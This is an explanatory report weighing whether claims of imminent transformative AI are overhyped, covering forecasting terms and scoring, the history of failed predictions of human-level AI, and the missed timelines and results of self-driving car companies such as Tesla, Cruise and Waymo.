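# Are Claims That Transformative AI Is Imminent Overhyped? Past Technology Promises and Today's Evidence

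## What is being claimed when people say transformative AI is near?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. In late 2026, people disagree about whether it is close. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario "AI 2027", forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027. Meta's chief AI officer announced the same month that "Superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best people at virtually every intellectual task. The computer scientist Cal Newport denies that Anthropic or OpenAI can build it, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can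 Still Cause Harm*. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam expects very rapid progress but no sudden leap to superintelligence.

### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people do. One such system could draft a contract about as well as a lawyer and plan a clinical trial about as well as a medical researcher. More precise definitions differ a lot. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight definitions of AGI and closely related concepts. Language models mostly drafted this RAND report, and the researchers then checked it. OpenAI's charter sets the threshold at "most economically valuable work" but doesn't specify what "most" means. The AI Futures Project often forecasts something stricter, AI that beats top human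 experts at virtually all tasks.

The wording of a question can move a forecast by decades. AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording of the questions.

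AGI is defined by what a system can do, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world. Forecasters often set the threshold for transformative AI at a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. If a company built an AI that could do every office job, but regulators kept it out of most offices, it would be AGI without being transformative. An AI that could only do laboratory science, but did it very fast, might transform the world without being AGI.

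A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive. "A 50% chance by 2032 and an 80% chance by 2045" is a usable timeline once the speaker has said what is supposed to arrive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several things people may be forecasting: a system with particular abilities, an effect in the physical world, or the point after which human decisions can no longer change the course of events. Two people with the same expectations can give dates years apart because they are forecasting different events.

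Many timelines lean on a measure that METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes with a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

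1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock, which gives most tasks a length in human time.
2. The AI attempts each task six times.
3. The researchers fit a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter.

GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so its 50% horizon did not mean it had an even chance on every two-hour task.

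METR's time horizon mainly covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, using tidy tasks with clear success criteria. The people it compares AI with are closer to new hires than to someone who knows the project well. It does not measure how long an AI can run on its own, and METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. In May 2026, METR added a warning that its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours.

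Uplift is how much faster or more productive people are with AI than without it. If a programmer finishes in one day what would otherwise take two, the uplift is twofold. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports that in mid-2026 Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, while the typical respondent in a survey of 130 employees estimated a fourfold gain in output from AI. Anthropic said the figures probably overstate the true gain, since more code is not necessarily better code. Even a true fourfold uplift for staff would not make AI progress four times faster, because experiments also need computing power and time to run. Lifland and colleagues' estimate that AI has sped up overall progress at Anthropic by 1.7 times is therefore a considerably stronger claim than saying its employees have become 1.7 times as productive.

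The last and most contested term is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does more of that research. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), Harvard law and computer science professor Jonathan Zittrain described it as someone asking an AI to create a better child, then asking that child to create its own child, and so on.

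Companies define recursive self-improvement differently. Anthropic uses the term only for a system that can design and develop its successor fully autonomously. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration*, uses it for any process "by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems". Under OpenAI's definition, it has already begun, since AI writes most of the new code at several leading companies. Nobody has publicly shown a system that meets Anthropic's definition. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

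In *Iron Makes Iron*, on the site Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball helps clear up the confusion by distinguishing weak recursion from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself, as when Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself, which as far as anyone knows has never happened. Ball sees ample evidence of the weak kind at AI companies and almost none of the strong kind. He works at OpenAI and so has some interest in that conclusion, though he was writing in a personal capacity and his conclusion fits what the RAND researchers found. Forecasters who want a firmer marker often use the "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human AI researchers working without AI.

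### Three separate claims

Someone who says that transformative AI is near is usually making three claims at once:

1. AI abilities will keep growing fast.
2. AI will soon automate AI research, and will then far surpass people.
3. Society will be radically different soon after that.

The philosopher Dan Williams divides these claims a little differently in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He counts self-improvement and superintelligence as two claims, and thinks any responsible sceptic must already accept that AI's abilities are growing fast. Each claim combines a direction of change with a speed and a scale. A person can agree that AI will take over more and more of AI research but expect this to take fifteen years, where enthusiasts say two. Williams is sympathetic to the sceptics but thinks their best arguments challenge only the speed and scale, and are not decisive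 even there.

Many people accept the earlier claims on the list but not the later ones. Naam accepts the first claim and doubts the second. The commentator Richard Hanania grants that those who predicted fast improvement "have clearly been correct", but asks where the growth and the job losses are. This position is consistent. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across whole sectors. Software can spread much faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months), so a similar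 lag is possible for AI but should not be assumed.

The claims also become less certain when combined. In an invented example, a person might give 90% to continued fast growth over the next three years, 40% to automated AI research and superintelligence if that growth continues, and 40% to rapid social change if superintelligence comes. The probability of the whole sequence is then about 14%, so this person is nearly sure of the first claim but thinks all three together are unlikely. Many arguments about hype are never resolved because one side cites a new mathematical proof, which bears on the first claim, and the other answers with employment figures, which bear on the third.

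### What "overhyped" means for a probability

A claim is overhyped if the speaker shows more confidence, or names an earlier date, than the evidence supports. If 2027 ends without AGI, someone who promised it for that year was wrong, but someone who gave it a 30% chance was not, because they also gave a 70% chance that it wouldn't arrive.

Forecasts stated as probabilities can be tested if someone keeps a record of how they turn out. One missed date is very weak evidence against a careful forecaster, but a long run of misses is strong evidence. Suppose an enthusiast gives a 30% chance that AGI will arrive in a given year, a sceptic gives 3%, and it doesn't arrive. The enthusiast had given that outcome a 70% chance and the sceptic 97%, so the result favours the sceptic by only about 1.4 to 1. Had AGI arrived, the result would have favoured the enthusiast by 10 to 1. If the two disagree in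 the same way about ten unrelated predictions and all ten fail, the sceptic's small advantages multiply to roughly 26 to 1.

A forecast's wording also affects how it will be judged. Lifland and colleagues subtitled their November post "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In the text, they say that a superhuman AI researcher will *likely* arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If 2027 passes without either development, the subtitle will look much more mistaken than the probabilities. If governments force a long pause, nobody can fairly score the forecast, because its assumption of no slowdown will have failed.

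### Median and mode

A forecast spread over many years can be summarized by more than one date, including the mode, which is the single most likely year, and the median, which is the date by which arrival is 50% likely. For example, a forecaster might give 18% to 2027, 14% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 9% to 2030, and scatter the remaining 49% over later years and "never". The most likely year is 2027, but the total probability does not pass 50% until 2030. The mode often comes before the median because there is a limit to how early AI can arrive but not to how late.

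The confusion has already produced misleading news. "AI 2027" built its story around a modal year, the single year judged most likely. When AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, published a new model at the end of 2025, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported a delay of about three years. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that this and other articles had compared an old mode with the output of a new model run on median assumptions, and said the forecasters had never been confident of 2027. Their objection to the method was fair, but their forecasts had also moved later by any measure. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, moved his median from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026. The forecasters admit that they had not displayed their old medians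 very prominently, which made the mistake easy to make.

### Scoring a set of forecasts

The crudest way to score predictions is by the share that came true. This suits promises made without a stated probability, such as a company's product dates, but people can score well by predicting only safe things.

The better test for probabilities is calibration, meaning that about 30% of the events to which a forecaster gave a 30% chance should happen. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025, as Williams recounts. The Brier score, a common penalty for a single forecast, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting an event that occurs as 1. The superforecasters' forecast scores about 0.95, where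 1 is the worst possible; a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Still, events with a 2.3% chance occur about once in 43 tries, so a single miss cannot show that a group is badly calibrated. Nobody can yet check calibration on AGI itself because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the field lacks resolved forecasts, so scorekeepers have to use intermediate milestones.

The direction of a forecaster's errors is often more informative than their number, because someone who keeps missing on the same side has a bias that others can correct for. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon of any AI model would be 24 hours by the end of the year. This was her median guess, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March, one model's time horizon was already estimated at roughly 12 hours, and Cotra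 judged her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). That judgement was partly subjective because the 12-hour estimate was very noisy, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. As the title indicates, Cotra had underestimated AI capabilities before.

### Four ways a promise can fail

Promises about technology fail in different ways, so just counting one as "failed" hides a good deal. Mint's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* reports a current example of such a promise, OpenAI's goal of creating an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The goal is not a guarantee, but it has a date.

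The system might come late, say in 2032, or never. These two failures would look the same in April 2028, so any verdict of "never" is provisional.

The promised technology might also arrive in a narrower form, as a system that runs experiments well but needs people to choose which ones to run. Whether that fulfills the promise is hard to settle, because a company can loosen its definition of success over time. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Someone who expected an intern to notice which questions are worth asking would say OpenAI had delivered only part of what it promised.

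Finally, the automated researcher might work as described but lose money because it costs more to run than it brings in. It would then be a failed investment, but the technology could still change the world under other owners.

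## How did earlier predictions of human-level AI turn out?

People have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive for about as long as electronic computers have existed. Most of the forecasts made from 1950 to 2019 whose dates have passed were too early, often by decades. The record is less clear than the usual lists of embarrassing quotations suggest, because some of the famous forecasters hedged, some meant something narrower than human-level AI, and one may never have said what a magazine printed.

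### The famous forecasts

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game, now called the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden computer and tries to tell which is which. Turing thought that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. No program could do this in 2000. Language models now more or less can, so Turing was roughly 25 years too early. His goal was also fairly modest, because fooling someone for five minutes is much easier than doing the full range of intellectual work people do.

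Two founders of AI research were bolder. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, the text of a talk that Herbert Simon gave at a banquet in November 1957, made four predictions for the next ten years:

1. A digital computer would be "the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it.
2. A computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
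4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of such programs.

The chess prediction came true thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020).

The mathematician Richard Bellman complained to the journal in *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*. He proposed a "Principle of Optimism" for people who make forecasts, which was "Never make negative predictions." Forty years later, Simon still defended the four predictions. In correspondence about the chess forecast (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

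Simon also famously predicted that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the old forecasts in 2016 for the foundation Open Philanthropy, traced the prediction to 1960. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in some manual work, some services and some kinds of problem solving, so Muehlhauser doubts that he was describing human-level AI. This context softens the economic forecast, but it does much less to soften the technical one, which had plainly failed by 1980. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* dates the prediction to 1965, which would move the deadline to 1985, but it had failed by then too.

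I. J. Good, a mathematician and wartime codebreaker, made at least four forecasts. In 1959, he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which put it between 1972 and 1989. In 1962, he predicted that an explosion in which machines design better machines would come in 1978. In 1965, he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine, one far beyond the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, before 2000. By 1970, he had moved his estimate to 1994, give or take ten years. Good deserves some credit for stating his uncertainty, but his ranges were still much too narrow. If "more probable than not" meant 55%, the 1965 miss counts only slightly against him.

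Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence "will be substantially solved". By any normal meaning of "generation", the prediction had failed by the end of the 1990s.

In a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, the journalist Brad Darrach attributed a much more extreme forecast to Minsky, that there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called the quotation "made up". There are good reasons to believe him. Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the Stanford robot Shakey could travel about the moon for months at a time, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said many of its direct quotations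 were imaginary or out of context. Muehlhauser could not establish what Minsky really expected in 1970, because the earliest record he found of Minsky giving a vaguer answer is from 1981. That answer was "four to 400 years", which Minsky borrowed from his colleague John McCarthy. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an online catalogue, still lists the *Life* quotation as Minsky's without mentioning his denial.

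In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted machines with humanlike abilities by about 2010. He estimated how much computing power the human brain has, then extended the trend in computer power until it reached that level. No such machine existed by 2010. His method assumes that the right programs will follow soon after the hardware is fast enough.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, also worked from trends in computing, and has a better record. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) split the forecasts for 2009 in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) into 172 statements. Nine volunteers judged them, allowing two extra years for them to come true. They rated 42% of the statements true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. Armstrong and his colleagues thought this impressive for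 such specific claims. They were less impressed by the reviews Kurzweil had commissioned, in which he scored 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. Most of these forecasts concerned products and computing power, so they are weak evidence of his judgement about human-level AI. His best-known prediction on that subject, that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, is still open. Given what language models can already do, it looks much more plausible than Moravec's.

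### Why the optimism seemed reasonable

Researchers in the 1950s could cite working programs as evidence for their predictions. Simon, Newell and their colleague J. C. Shaw had written a program that found proofs of mathematical theorems. Another program had learned to tell a handwritten O from an A. Others played "a pretty fair game of checkers" (draughts), designed small electric motors to a customer's specifications, and composed music in the style of Palestrina. Computers, which had existed for only about a decade, were also doing calculations that had previously required highly trained people.

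The theorem prover and its successor, the General Problem Solver, used heuristics, or rules of thumb for deciding what to try next, instead of trying every possibility. One was to compare the current state with the goal and look for a step that would reduce the difference. Another was to start from the goal and work out what would have to come just before it. People solve puzzles this way too, so the programs looked like a start on thinking in general. According to This Could Be Important's *Allen Newell*, their success seemed to confirm a belief at least as old as Aristotle, that reasoning is the glory of human intelligence. Many early researchers likewise believed that if a computer could play great chess, its programmers would have found the core of human thought.

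The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, was for ten people to spend two months working on machines that use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. The organisers expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these in a single summer. Armstrong and colleagues argue that this would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time. The organisers included McCarthy, Minsky and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and they had a record of reducing complicated problems to simple models that worked. They had also broken the task into parts and knew that exhaustive search was hopeless. But expecting intelligence from a computer of that period meant assuming that most of what the brain does is unnecessary. IBM's 701, which one of the organisers had designed, had 73,728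 bits of memory, about nine kilobytes.

### Why it failed

The researchers had judged how hard a task would be for a machine by how hard it is for people. Most people find it hard to prove theorems and easy to recognise a cup, so the researchers assumed that a machine that could prove theorems would soon be able to recognise cups. Recognising objects turned out to be harder for machines, a pattern now known as Moravec's paradox. Sight and movement need far more computation than formal reasoning, but people don't notice this because their brains do the work unconsciously.

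Language was hard for a related reason, which is that ordinary conversation relies on a huge number of facts that a grammar can't supply. In the sentence "She dropped the glass on the table and it broke", for example, a reader assumes that "it" means the glass because glasses are more fragile than tables. Shannon wrote in 1963 that first-rate machine translation would probably need some primitive notion of what the text means, and that this "may take some time and significant innovation".

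Even in formal domains, methods that worked on small problems broke down on larger ones. A chess player typically has about 30 legal moves, so each further move a program looks ahead multiplies the possibilities by about 30. Looking two moves ahead, one for each side, means considering about 900 possibilities, and looking six ahead means about 729 million. Heuristics reduce these numbers, but they still grow exponentially. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, which helped faster computers eventually succeed at it, but work in an office or a kitchen has no complete list of possible actions to search.

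The computer scientist Danny Hillis found MIT's AI laboratory in a state of "explosive growth" when he visited as a freshman in 1974. Within a few years Hillis was doing graduate work there, and "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that".

### The AI winters

Funders noticed that the early predictions were not coming true. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that no machine translation of general scientific text existed or was in immediate prospect, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation projects. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill delivered a critical report on AI to the British government, which responded by ending support for AI research at all but two universities. DARPA, the American defence research agency, cut its AI funding around the same time. Historians disagree about how bad this first "AI winter" was. Nils Nilsson, himself an early AI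 researcher, counts 1975 to 1985 as boom years.

The AI boom of the 1980s came from expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists to one narrow job. One at the Digital Equipment Corporation configured customers' computer orders and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. American companies formed a research consortium in response, and Britain restored the funding it had cut after the Lighthill report. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

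Many researchers had doubts well before the boom ended. The term "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel, where Drew McDermott warned that excessive expectations could bring one on. Expert systems could not learn, and they beat specialists at only a few very narrow jobs. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, the Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without producing the intelligent machines its planners had wanted, and funding for AI shrank again.

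Muehlhauser thinks the excitement before this second winter was about commercial products, so the common description of it as another failed promise of human-level AI is mostly a mistake. The collection of old forecasts he worked from contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec, and none had much to do with expert systems. The 1980s are therefore better evidence about overselling a useful but limited technology than about the dates people gave for AGI.

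### Counting the predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tried to assess how forecasters did in general, which a handful of quotations can't show. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) had searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if forecasters gave a range and the year they gave a 50% chance if they gave probabilities. Converting remarks such as "during this century" into a year took some guesswork.

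Predicted dates for human-level AI varied widely, and forecasts were often fifty years apart. Over a third fell between 16 and 25 years after the forecast was made, which fits the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala found this cluster among both experts (21 of 62 predictions) and non-experts (13 of 33), and a similar pattern in the 15 predictions that had already failed. They concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of laypeople, and that recent forecasts probably suffered from the same errors as the old ones.

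Armstrong and Sotala had expected the predictions to be poor. Experts tend to judge well when a task repeats and they quickly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Someone who predicts the arrival of a machine that has never existed gets no such feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress by "grind", where more money and work bring steady results, from progress that needs a new insight. People can predict grind fairly well. Building AI might be more like proving the Riemann hypothesis, and nobody in 2012 had a good way to predict when someone would do that.

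The finding about experts, which people still repeat, came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published data had no column for expertise. One column recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, and "expert authority" was a possible entry. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently counted everyone with that entry as an expert and everyone else as a layperson. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala both accepted the correction. Sotala (2016), in a post of the same name, added that the general case against expert forecasts still stood, because the experts disagreed widely and many old predictions had failed.

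Armstrong then redid part of the analysis with people sorted by their actual work. The table combines his results with medians from *Group Differences in AI Predictions* by AI Impacts, the research project where Katja Grace found the error.

| Forecaster | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead | Median date, forecasts since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
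| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | about 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

So experts and laypeople did differ, and the people working directly on AGI were among the most optimistic. The groups are tiny (six "others" since 2000), and we can't yet tell from the table who was more accurate, because most of the predicted dates haven't arrived. The table does fit the simple explanation that people who think AGI is close are more likely to work on it.

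In its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts also re-examined the data as a whole. It removed duplicates, survey averages and entries that weren't about general AI, and added some missing predictions, which left 65. Only the six predictions from before 1980 stood out as unusually optimistic. Forecasts from before and after 2000 placed AI similarly far ahead. People also didn't tend to predict that AI would arrive just in time to save them from death, a popular theory that Armstrong and Sotala had already rejected. The correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait was practically zero.

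AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a subtler flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predict AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, all three of the 1980 dates have failed, but only two of the 1990 dates and one of the 2000 dates. Half of the failed predictions are then 10-year ones, though only a third of all the predictions were. Failed predictions therefore have shorter timelines on average, even if forecasters predict the same way every decade. If the failed predictions look just like the full set, the newer predictions must differ from the older ones, which is roughly the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

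Predictions do cluster around twenty years away, but only weakly, and the pattern has innocent explanations. Open Philanthropy suggested that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, partly because ten years feels like the soonest reasonable answer when there is no clear path. Giving the same answer every year can even be rational, since someone who thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year will always put the median about twenty years away.

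AI Impacts concluded in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* that two biases probably matter. Optimists are more likely to become experts, which could bring the median forward by around two decades in the most optimistic groups. Exciting forecasts are also more likely to be published, which might bring it forward by a bit less than one decade. On this view, individual forecasts are clearly unreliable, but the full range may still carry some information. This evidence comes from a small and lopsided sample. AI Impacts knew of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 predictions came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012.

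### How widespread was the optimism?

Muehlhauser places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973 and thinks later writers exaggerate the hype even in that period. Most early AI papers gave no dates. Shannon wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a 1961 panel, Minsky said an IBM 704 with more memory might still be able to match a person's intelligence in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. (A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times faster than a 704.) He also bet that the machine could eventually read handwriting faster than a human. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who said he was no expert on computers, called these "nice bets" but asked how long they would have to wait.

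The best evidence on ordinary researchers is a 1972 survey in which 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. About 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose 20 to 50 years, and 42% chose more than 50. The median estimate was further off than in most surveys since 2005, though the form apparently offered no option between 20 and 50 years, which may have made the median later. They were much more cautious than Simon or Minsky, but nearly three in five gave a date that has now passed.

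### The sceptics' mistakes

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the best of the early critics. In "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a 1965 report for RAND, he argued that people rely on context and unconscious perception in ways the programs of the day could not copy, and that AI kept repeating a cycle of early success, grand claims and unexpected difficulty. Muehlhauser and Armstrong and colleagues both found the critique largely correct, and for the right reasons. AI researchers mostly ignored or misrepresented it, partly because of its mocking tone.

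But Dreyfus went further than his argument allowed. He suggested that the boundary of what computers could do "may be near", and that digital computers offered no direct way to build intelligent machines. By 2011, digital computers had beaten the best human chess players, produced usable translations and won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Dreyfus had correctly identified the flaws in the methods of 1965 but didn't allow for researchers finding others. He later said he had never called these achievements impossible, though Armstrong and colleagues think the original text strongly suggests a limit.

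Other sceptics did worse. In 1961, the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that translation needs intuition and that computers cannot have it. He also seemed to deny that machines could learn at all, even though he admitted that a draughts program already did.

Some later pessimism came from inside the field. The economist Robin Hanson informally asked AI experts how far their own specialities had progressed towards human ability in the previous twenty years. About half of the answers were between 5% and 10%. AI Impacts notes that at that pace, human-level AI would be more than 200 years away in most fields, but the pace has since changed a great deal. A 2016 survey asked fellows of the main American AI society when they expected superintelligence. None of the 80 who replied expected it within ten years, and they were right. Two-thirds said it would take more than 25 years, and a quarter said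 it would never come.

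## What became of companies' promises about self-driving cars, medical AI and other AI products?

The researchers who predicted human-level AI were mostly guessing about a machine far in the future. Companies promise particular products, usually within a few years, so their record is easier to check. They have been bad at predicting when their products would be ready, but the later outcomes vary much more, from a taxi service that provides half a million rides a week to outright fraud.

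### Self-driving cars

In 2013 Nissan said it would have several commercially viable self-driving cars ready by 2020. In August 2016 Ford announced that it would put a car with no steering wheel or pedals on the road within five years (Durbin (2016), *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*). A month later Lyft's president, John Zimmer, predicted that most Lyft rides would be in fully driverless cars by 2021 (IBTimes UK, *Lyft president predicts 'majority' of its rides will be in self-driving cars*). He also expected people to stop owning cars because autonomous rides would be cheaper (Krisher (2016), *Exec*).

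None of this happened on time. Nissan's most advanced cars still needed an attentive driver in 2020. Lyft sold its self-driving division to Toyota for $550 million in 2021, the year self-driving cars were supposed to be providing most of its rides. Ford had put $1 billion into the start-up Argo AI, but gave up on it in 2022 and wrote off $2.7 billion.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has missed more than twenty of his own dates for self-driving since 2013. In October 2016 he said that by the end of 2017 a Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York without anyone touching it, even to charge. Early in 2018, The Drive reported that Tesla had confirmed the trip never took place. Musk then said it was three to six months away. Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) describes an owner's drive of over 2,700 miles from California to South Carolina in which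 he never had to intervene. A few weeks later, according to The Drive, a private team covered the promised route to New York hands-off. This was about eight years after Musk's deadline, and the software still required a person in the car to supervise it.

Musk's other famous promise, from April 2019, was that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla's first paid rides began in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat. Musk planned to have 500 cars there by the end of that year, but only about 20 were running unsupervised in June 2026, according to 刘's *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后* (2026) in China's National Business Daily. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* cites a crowd-sourced count of more than 1,300 Tesla robotaxis by December. That is about 0.13% of a million, six years after the deadline, and some of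 those cars still carry a supervisor.

General Motors bought the start-up Cruise in 2016 for at least $1 billion (ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*) and planned to launch robotaxis in dense cities in 2019. Cruise eventually carried passengers around San Francisco without a driver. In October 2023, one of its cars dragged a woman along the road after another vehicle had hit her, and Cruise was not fully open with regulators about it. GM suspended the service and in December 2024 stopped funding it. GM (2024) blamed the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market. Estimates of what GM had spent on Cruise range from nearly $10 billion (IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*) to more than $10 billion (Rivard, 2024, *GM to Stop Robotaxi Development Work and Focus on Super Cruise*).

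### What Waymo delivered

Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, built a robotaxi business. Its paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in March 2026 (Oh, *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). In September it reached 14 American cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

Waymo's safety record is good. The company reports that in 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury. It puts the difference at 841 injury crashes, which implies that Waymo had about 185 and human drivers would have had about 1,025. This is the company's own analysis, but it covers a lot of driving, and a modest error in the estimate for human drivers couldn't explain so large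 a gap. But 270 million miles is still too few to tell whether the cars also reduce deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to produce only about three deaths over that distance.

Driverless cars still have problems with unusual situations. On 11 November 2026 California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them drove into a closed construction zone and another tried to get past police who were slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere (Kelety (2026), *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company had already tried to fix how its cars handle construction zones after similar incidents in May. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo's cars also entered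 flooded streets in Georgia and Texas and passed school buses with their stop arms out. Crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the company had put many more cars on the road, and its crash rate per mile is falling (Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026)).

Growth may also have slowed. Waymo's target was a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026. In mid-November it was still saying "over half a million", and FutureSearch, a forecasting service, calls the target highly improbable. But FutureSearch also notes that weekly driverless miles rose by about half between the second quarter and late November, so the actual number of rides has probably risen too. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimated Waymo's revenue at $355 million a year in February 2026, which is small for a company investors valued at $126 billion. Alphabet,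 its parent, doesn't publish Waymo's profits.

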